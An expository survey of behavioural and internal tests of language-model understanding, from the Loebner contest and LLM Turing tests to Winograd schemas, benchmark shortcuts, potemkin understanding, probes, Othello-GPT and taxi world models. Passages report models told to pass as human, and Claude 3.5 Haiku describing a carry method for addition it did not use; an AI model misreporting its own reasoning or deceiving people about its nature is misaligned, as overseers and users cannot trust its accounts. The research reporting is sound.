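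The first public contest based on the Turing test took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner had endowed a prize, and the committee that ran it included Dennett and Weizenbaum. Its members knew that no program of the day could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each terminal to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked to six programs and two people, ranked them from least to most human, and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. On average they ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten put the winning program on the human side of the line.

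Joseph Weintraub's program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its nonsense counted as staying on topic. Shieber (1994) reports in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that he asked Weintraub how he would have exposed the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, which the rules forbade. Three judges in the same test mistook a woman who discussed Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much for a person.

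Shieber, who refereed the contest, compares Weintraub's trick with PARRY, Kenneth Colby's program that imitated a paranoid patient. In a 1972 experiment, psychiatrists could not tell transcripts of PARRY from those of real patients, who also gave irrelevant replies. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

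In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at another contest that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction for a pass mark. The boy's supposed age and nationality also gave judges a reason to excuse gaps in his knowledge and his poor English.

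### Controlled three-party studies

Language models became serious competitors in the Turing test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the first controlled studies in which models passed a three-party version. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) presents these studies with a longer follow-up. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment service each played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

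Every language model received background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some also received a persona describing an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine to be the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
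| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with games fixed at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

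Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and they also ran Turing's game with a man and a woman, because Turing had defined success by comparison with that game. Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of 37 games, but told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37, or 43%. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to say that language models have passed the Turing test.

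That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They tested one model, with instructions to write formally, and Jones and Bergen's models also did badly without the right persona. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time, compared with 43% in the game with a man and a woman. GPT-4.5 would therefore probably have passed by Turing's own criterion too, although the two studies had different participants and time limits.

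It is less clear what passing shows. Interrogators took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, though GPT-4o can write programs and summarise contracts and ELIZA cannot. Some chose ELIZA because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk, and one of the more reliable signs of a real person was not knowing something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and the results support him. A high score shows that a system can imitate a person in conversation, which takes considerable competence with language, but a low score may only mean that the system was not instructed to use slang.

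### Winograd schemas

The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a test that did not reward pretence. In 2011 he proposed one based on pronouns:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too small" differ only in one adjective, but "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar does not help to identify "it", and Hector Levesque thought that a program would need to know something about putting objects into containers. He named these puzzles Winograd schemas after a sentence by Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. He also warned against schemas that a program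 could solve by word association. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program needs no knowledge of the situation to work out who "they" are, because pills are never pregnant.

People get over 90% of these puzzles right. At a 2016 competition the best program got 58%, when guessing would have scored about 45%. Three years later Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90% on Levesque's collection. They took a network already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar puzzles they had paid people to write.

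Programs solved the puzzles without being given knowledge of containers, at least in the form Levesque had in mind. Later checks found that more than a tenth of his collection broke his own rule about association, and many of the sentences were on the internet, so they could have been in a model's training data. In 2022 several researchers who had helped run the challenge, including Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, wrote with colleagues that it had been defeated, but that solving it had not required the common sense they had hoped to test.

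Their reservations apply better to the systems of 2019 than to today's. A current model can solve a newly written schema, explain the answer, and say what would happen if the suitcase were made of rubber. Leaked test sentences and word associations cannot explain all of these abilities.

### Shortcuts in "language understanding" benchmarks

Two widely used collections of tests, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its harder successor SuperGLUE, have "understanding" in their names. GLUE has nine tasks. SuperGLUE has eight, including reading comprehension, causal reasoning and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Beyond rating scales* counted 20 models that scored above the human baseline by September 2022.

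Researchers already had reasons to distrust such scores. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a task in which a model picks the assumption that makes an argument work. BERT scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" in an option often gave the answer away. When they added a reversed copy of each question, so that these cues no longer favoured either option, BERT did no better than guessing.

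In the same year Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a set of sentence pairs to catch a different shortcut, assuming that one sentence implies another if they share most of their words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though nearly all the words are the same. BERT had scored about 84% on the ordinary test of implication. On pairs like this one, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it was right less than a fifth of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%. The ordinary test contained so few of these pairs that the shortcut had barely lowered BERT's score.

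The HANS test set is named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner. Hans's ability was in reading people, who tensed slightly as his taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it.

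Larger models have since become much better at such traps, and a current one can explain who paid whom in the doctor sentence. Their improvement does not make BERT's old scores any more valid, but it means that evidence of a shortcut in one model is not evidence about its successors. Why a network settles on a shortcut is a question about its internal workings.

### The reversal curse and the pull of probable answers

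Some studies test whether a model does equally well on questions that would be equally easy for anyone who had grasped the matter. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and then to name the children of those parents. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but usually could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Overall, it named the parent 79% of the time and the child 33% of the time.

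Fame might explain this, because more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the name always came first in training, the models could not say who had composed the piece, and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

The same models answered correctly when the sentence about Hawthorne was in the prompt. They could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", and the failure was in retrieving what they had stored during training. The gap between the two directions persisted in later models. In 2025 the team that built LLaDA, a different kind of network, tested GPT-4o on famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o supplied the next line 83% of the time and the previous line 34%. A system that can search the web can look up a fact in either direction,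 but searching does not change how the network stored it.

A second study of this kind, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by McCoy and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. A person following this rule would decode a strange message as well as an ordinary one. GPT-4 recovered the message 51% of the time when it was a probable string of words and 13% when it was improbable. The model was partly applying the rule and partly producing likely English.

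OpenAI's o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, did far better when McCoy and colleagues tested it in 2024. It improved across the whole range of messages, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was something people were likely to write, scoring 92% on the most probable messages and 47% on the least. A model that can run its own code can avoid this problem, because a three-line program decodes every message equally well. Choosing to write that program is also a sign of competence, though of a different kind from doing the decoding.

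### Potemkin understanding

Students who can define a concept can usually also use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether the same holds for language models. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When they asked it to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when they asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

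The paper offers an account of why exams work for people. There are many possible ways to misunderstand a haiku, but people fall into only a few. Someone who believes that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a handful of questions is enough to expose the mistake. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, meaning a function that marks every relevant definition or example as valid or invalid. Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S such that

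if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly has the concept. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would. If it answers all the keystone questions correctly but is still wrong elsewhere, it has *potemkin understanding*, named after Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept correctly can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to classify examples of the concepts, generate new ones, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these questions a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions they doubled the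 share, so that guessing gives a rate of 1.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The columns are easy to misread because the classification rate is doubled. A rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 27% of the classification questions wrong, fewer than the 40% they got wrong when generating examples.

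These error rates are high for concepts the models could define, but some people might show the same pattern. Mancoridis and colleagues argued from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not report human scores on the same tasks. Their argument is convincing for rhymes but less so for game theory, where many students can define a dominant strategy and still fail to construct a game that has one.

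Another test measured whether models were consistent with their own answers. Each model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged it without being told where it came from. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 0.03. In a further test, each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong.

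Mancoridis and colleagues describe the rate from this last test, 0.62 across all models, as a lower bound. The claim is doubtful because the models also had to write slightly incorrect answers on purpose, and a model that failed to do so would raise the rate even if it graded everything properly. o3-mini scored 0.66 on this test, although it had been almost perfectly consistent about its own examples.

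The reasoning models in the study were early ones, and models of 2026 can write a competent ABAB stanza on request, so the rhyme example no longer describes what models can do. Its warning about tests still applies, because a system that has read thousands of definitions can easily produce a correct one.

Models can also succeed at a task without correctly explaining why. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, and choose settings for training neural networks. He compared how often their changes worked with how often their explanations matched the measurements. In the domain where the real causes were mostly hidden, the changes worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were correct. Where the causes were easier to observe, the changes worked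 30 points less often. The explanations were equally fluent in both domains. The two domains differ in many respects, so this is thin evidence that hidden causes are responsible, and the uncertainty on the 61-point difference between the two gaps runs from 33 to 91. But it is good evidence that a model's explanation of why something worked should not count as a sign that it knew why.

### A refuted conjecture

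Despite these failures, models have also succeeded at a task nobody could have prepared them for. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes a certain sort of logical formula true. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a proof that the program Lean had checked line by line. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found with no human input.

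As a behavioural test, this avoids most of the problems above. The answer was not in the training text, and much of that text suggested the opposite, since many published results assumed the hypothesis was true. Fluent or persuasive writing also cannot make Lean accept a bad proof, whereas contest judges and the people who questioned Clever Hans could be misled.

The result refutes the prediction that language models will only rearrange what people have already said. Turing listed a version of this prediction, that a machine could never "do something really new", among the objections of his day. A defender of the prediction could say that the proof is built from known steps, but mathematicians build their proofs that way too.

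Other sceptics made more careful predictions. The sociologist of science Harry Collins allows that computers can find things that people cannot in closed domains with clean data or fixed rules, including mathematics. His paper *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had the harder job of deciding what counted as data. Collins holds that scientists settle such matters as members of a community, in a language they develop together, and that a model trained on the community's text is not a member.

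The refutation is not evidence against this, because Lean's rules determine in advance what counts as a proof. One reply is that models already coin labels that other copies of the model use, as with the fault in a large program, and that within days of the refutation human researchers were reworking a machine's idea as they would a colleague's. Collins can answer that the researchers, not the machine, decided what the idea was worth. If so, his argument is partly about whom scientists will accept as a colleague, which better models alone cannot settle. He does say what would change his mind. He sets consciousness aside and asks only whether a machine can mimic human intelligence, and he answers "Not yet".

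The proof does not affect Searle's position. He never predicted that a program would fail a test, so no test result can be evidence against it.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A person who loses track of a long, nested sentence has run out of memory but may know the grammar perfectly well. The horse Clever Hans performed well without the competence that people credited him with. Every test of behaviour has to allow for both kinds of mismatch.

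Researchers have worried mostly about crediting language models with abilities they lack. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2026), argue that this has led to the neglect of two opposite mistakes. *Auxiliary oversight* is overlooking a side condition that stops a model from showing an ability it has. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so its error is weak evidence that it cannot count. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing an ability because the model does not exercise it as humans do. A network may add numbers by a method no child learns at school and still be able to add. Turing made a similar point when he conceded that a machine might think quite differently from a man.

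A determined defender of a model could find an auxiliary factor to excuse every failure. The remedy is to name the factor, remove it and test again. The reversal curse disappears when the fact is put in the prompt, so the trouble was with recall. Poor recall does not explain GPT-4o's failure to rhyme, since the rule was already in its context and the model could recognise afterwards that it had broken it.

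Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and thinks its testers should learn from people who study other minds that cannot be interviewed. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast interview, she proposes six principles for assessing machine cognition. She draws on methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, and uses the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale. Such work is convincing mostly because of its control conditions. Pfungst learned more by hiding the questioner from Hans than anyone had by asking the horse harder sums, and Niven and Kao learned more by reversing their questions than from BERT's score of 77%.

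Such controls can rule out shortcuts one at a time, and only those that somebody has thought of. Success on enough varied and unfamiliar cases can still be a strong argument for competence, since a finite table like LOOK-UP must fail on some questions. But if two systems have given the same answers to every question asked so far, their behaviour gives no way to choose between them. Millière and Rathkopf therefore recommend combining behavioural experiments with studies of the mechanisms that produce the answers.

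## Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can look inside a neural network as well as question it. They can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do so freely with a person's brain.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that grounding is partly an empirical question. Linguists and philosophers disagree about how much of meaning depends on contact with the world, so she thinks a model's lack of a camera or a body cannot disqualify it in advance. Researchers can instead compare the concepts of a text-only model with those of a system that has such contact. If every concept in one has a counterpart in the other, and all the relations between concepts are preserved, then any computation on the grounded concepts could in principle run on the ungrounded ones with the same result. If the two sets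 differ, data from people should show which better accounts for human meaning.

Pavlick's group compared models trained on the language of cooking videos with and without the video, and found no measurable difference. She does not count this as support for her view, because the group may have added the video badly. Her argument is also more about competence than about what words refer to, since Putnam's reinterpretations of words change what they refer to while preserving every relation among concepts.

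### Probes and interventions

At each layer, a network holds a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token, which researchers call its *activity*. A *probe* is a small classifier that they train to read some property off this activity:

1. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the property, such as a position on a grid, and save the activity at one layer.
2. They train the probe to predict the property from the saved numbers.
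3. They test it on inputs it has not seen.

The simplest probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results:

ŷ = Wh + b

Here h is the activity, W and b are the probe's weights, and ŷ is its prediction. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) used this formula to recover x and y coordinates from the late layers of models that find paths on small grids.

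An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network represents the property. The probe may have computed the property itself, since a powerful enough classifier could learn the rules of a game from a record of the moves. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input. Researchers check for both problems by training the same probe on an untrained network or on scrambled labels. If the probe does nearly as well in these tests, its original accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents the property.

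A network may compute information that has no effect on its output. Researchers test for an effect with an *intervention*, in which they change the network's activity so that the probe reads a different value, let the network finish, and check whether the output changes as predicted. In one experiment that Pavlick describes, researchers edited a model's stored fact about Pierre Curie so that his field became medicine, and the model's predictions about his career changed to match.

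An intervention shows that a state affects the output, but not how the network computes that output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

### Colour words and compass directions

Colour is a convenient test of what text contains, because psychologists have mapped which colours look alike to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether words with similar vectors in text-only models name colours that look similar. They used 330 colour samples that 51 Americans had named. For the 18 most common colour words, they ranked all the pairs by vector similarity and by visual similarity, then compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

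BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when every colour word appeared in the same set of sentences. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the relation disappeared. A linear map they trained from word vectors to colours explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than the same map trained on scrambled colours.

Plain counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17 on the ranking test, and fastText, a simple set of word embeddings, scored 0.23. A sceptic can say that the pattern comes from word statistics and that BERT adds little to it. A defender can answer that word statistics evidently carry some of the structure of human colour vision. The match is weaker for words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army", where they don't describe a colour. Abdou and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so they did not show that the models use this structure.

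Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could connect its words to a small, unfamiliar world. The world was a grid of 0s with a single 1, written as text. When the 1 was in the top right corner, the correct answer was "northeast". They gave the model examples for some directions, such as north and east, and then tested it on others, such as south and west. For colours, they replaced the grid with numerical colour codes.

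Web pages contain many labelled grids and colour codes, so a model might succeed from memory. Patel and Pavlick therefore also used *rotated* worlds, which turned every compass direction by the same angle, so that "north" might consistently mean east. Someone told that "north" means east can still work out that "south" means west. In *scrambled* worlds they assigned the names at random, so there was no pattern from which to work out the rest. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for words it had seen no examples of.

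| | True world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing among suitable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it wasn't repeating grids from the web. The smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing. But GPT-3 was still wrong at least 70% of the time, and the worlds were themselves presented as text. The experiment also tested only the model's answers, so it is indirect evidence about what the model contains.

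### Othello-GPT

The best evidence that a network can build a model of its domain comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the legal moves from a record of the game normally requires working out the current position on the board.

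Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. Its vocabulary was the names of the 60 squares on which players can move. The training data did not state that the squares form a grid, that discs have colours or that the game has rules. After it was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

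To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which eliminated a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but not in a form that a weighted sum of its activations could read accurately.

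Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe read one square as the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, against 2.68 for its original predictions. On boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, which a list of memorised games could not cover, it made an average of 0.06 mistakes, against 2.59.

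A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so the labels swap every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method. A probe's failure may therefore show only that the network does not use the researchers' categories.

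From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler methods late in the game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move. Changing the board representation still changed its predictions in these positions, so the network seems to use more than one mechanism.

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict sequences, yet it has a model of the world those sequences describe, contrary to what the slogan "stochastic parrot" implied. But its world has 64 squares and fixed rules, and its training data contained no mistakes or lies.

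### Programs, diagnoses and rhymes

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT ran a similar test with a programming language, whose programs have defined meanings. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed several pairs of grids showing the world before and after it ran, but the model never saw the steps in between. Probes could still read the robot's intermediate states from the model's activity as it produced the program, and they became more accurate as the model's training went on.

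Jin and Rinard also checked whether the probe was working out the robot's movements itself. Without changing the model, they gave the instructions different meanings and trained new probes to read off where the robot would now be. If the activity merely recorded which instructions had occurred, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. The new probes did clearly worse, so the activity must have contained some of the results of following the original instructions. This is evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that a model cannot learn what code means from code alone. It doesn't cleanly refute the claim, because the grids gave the model some information about what programs do.

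Networks trained on ordinary text are much harder to analyze. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this in 2025. They trained a second network to reproduce the first one's calculations using units called *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to stand for one thing. The researchers then calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones and made a diagram of only the most important connections. The diagram is approximate and leaves part of the calculation unexplained.

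Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a case of a pregnant woman with a headache, high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, a pregnancy disorder that the prompt never mentioned, and these features led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

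The same project traced how the model writes rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before it had written the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "green", it ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The model produces one token at a time, but here it had chosen the last word in advance and written the line to end with it.

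The model activated many of the same features for smallness and for opposites when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Other features then selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language. SAM also used one representation for English and Chinese, but Schank's group designed that representation, while this model learned its shared features in training.

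### Impossible streets and wrong laws

In other experiments, networks predicted well but appeared to lack an accurate model of their domain. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each given as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N, NW and E. The best model chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, some streets labelled northwest faced east, and others passed over the streets in between. When they forced the taxi off its route three quarters of the time, the model's performance fell sharply. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map" of the city.

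Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same kind of model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from this activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to move the taxi elsewhere, the model's next turn was correct for the new location in 93% of 200 test cases. With a randomly chosen intersection, the edit worked in 8%. They also found activity that represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

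The errors came from the model losing its place on an accurate map. It stores 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens. Another intersection can then become the most active, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal there. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The share of detours it completed rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing its place does not explain all the failures.

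Vafa's conclusion about the map was therefore wrong for this model, but his warning about reliability still holds, because a model with a good map can still navigate badly.

A second experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in 2025, is harder to explain away. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict future positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had worked out Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When a program searched for a formula that fit these predictions, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

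This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require the underlying law. It isn't very surprising, though. A planet orbiting one star follows an ellipse, so anyone who can fit an ellipse to its past positions can predict the next ones without the idea of force, just as Kepler could describe the orbits decades before Newton explained them.

### Many mechanisms at once

Language models can do arithmetic correctly by methods nobody taught them. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3 adds and subtracts with a large collection of heuristics, each of which works only for a limited range of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model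 described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

Neither path could do the sum alone, but together they give an exact answer, so the model isn't merely guessing. Language models also have general mechanisms alongside narrow ones. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers and to answer questions such as which month comes eight months after June. For that question, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers.

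A network may also contain several mechanisms that can each perform the same task. In another 2026 study, Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off. Each search discouraged reusing connections found in earlier searches. Twenty searches produced several working sets with little overlap. A network may therefore have other mechanisms for a task besides the one researchers find, and it may still have the ability in cases where that one is absent.

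Mechanisms can also compete. Researchers found one inside a language model that correctly identifies whether an argument is valid from its logical form, but others that respond to whether the statements are plausible often override it. The model is more likely to reject a valid argument if it contains an implausible premise such as "All apples are vegetations". A model can also be accurate for partly the wrong reasons. In a 2025 experiment by Leon Eshuijs and colleagues, a GPT-2 model classified film reviews accurately as positive or negative, but relied partly on the names of the actors. Replacing one actor's name with another's often reversed the result.

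Queloz and Beckmann call this condition *polyphony* and base a revised concept of understanding on it. The finding of polyphony in networks also affects how to interpret the behavioural evidence. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it, and then recognised its mistake. Its answers can't show whether it lacked a mechanism for writing rhymes or had one that other mechanisms overrode.

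### Weak and strong world models

The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the networks were trained on different data. Beckmann and colleagues compared taxi models trained on different kinds of route.

| Training routes | Intersections readable from the activity | Intersections where editing the position usually works | Long rides without an illegal turn | Detours completed |
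|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with random variation | 17.1% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The last two models are the same size, so the routes probably account for most of the difference between them. A driver who always takes the quickest way never has to recover from a wrong turn and has little reason to learn the side streets. Othello-GPT also made far fewer illegal moves when trained on random games than on expert games (0.01% against 5.17%), although there were far more random games. A network's failure to learn a domain from one dataset is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with another.

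People also mean different things by "world model". In a weak sense, a network has one if it tracks the state of its domain and uses that information to produce its output. In a strong sense, it must have a single coherent account of the domain's states and rules that works in unfamiliar conditions and carries over to new tasks. A successful probe alone does not establish even the weak sense, because the network may not use what the probe finds. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that it has a world model in the weak sense. The taxi model has more than that, since its map is accurate, but it cannot use the map reliably. The orbit model lacks a world model in the strong sense, because what it learned about positions did not carry over to forces.

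Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that networks trained on games such as Othello tend to treat different positions alike if they allow the same next moves. They took this as a sign that the networks had learned something less than the true state of the game. The taxi model likewise represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways, but Beckmann and colleagues argue that this helps it. If the model confuses one intersection with another that has the same exits, its next turn is still legal, and it often recovers its place afterwards. A representation shaped by the training task can therefore also be accurate.

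### How the links form during training

Researchers can see when these representations appear by saving copies of a network as it learns. In the taxi model, information about legal turns and the direction of the destination appears before precise information about position. The model seems to sort intersections by their exits first and only later to tell apart those within each group. Beckmann and colleagues traced this in a single training run, so the order may not hold generally.

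Networks sometimes replace memorisation with a general method late in training. A small network trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, at first appeared only to have memorised its examples. With much longer training, long after it had mastered those examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Other researchers later found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

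In a 2025 experiment that Floridi discusses, Wu and colleagues looked for the moment when words become linked to things. They trained models on adults' conversations with children and gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for an object in the scene and one for the spoken word. The models therefore started with no connection between the "book" on the floor and the "book" in a sentence. During training, the object's presence began to make the spoken word more probable. This link formed mainly in the middle layers. Transformers and one newer kind of network developed it, but an older kind, which must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, did not.

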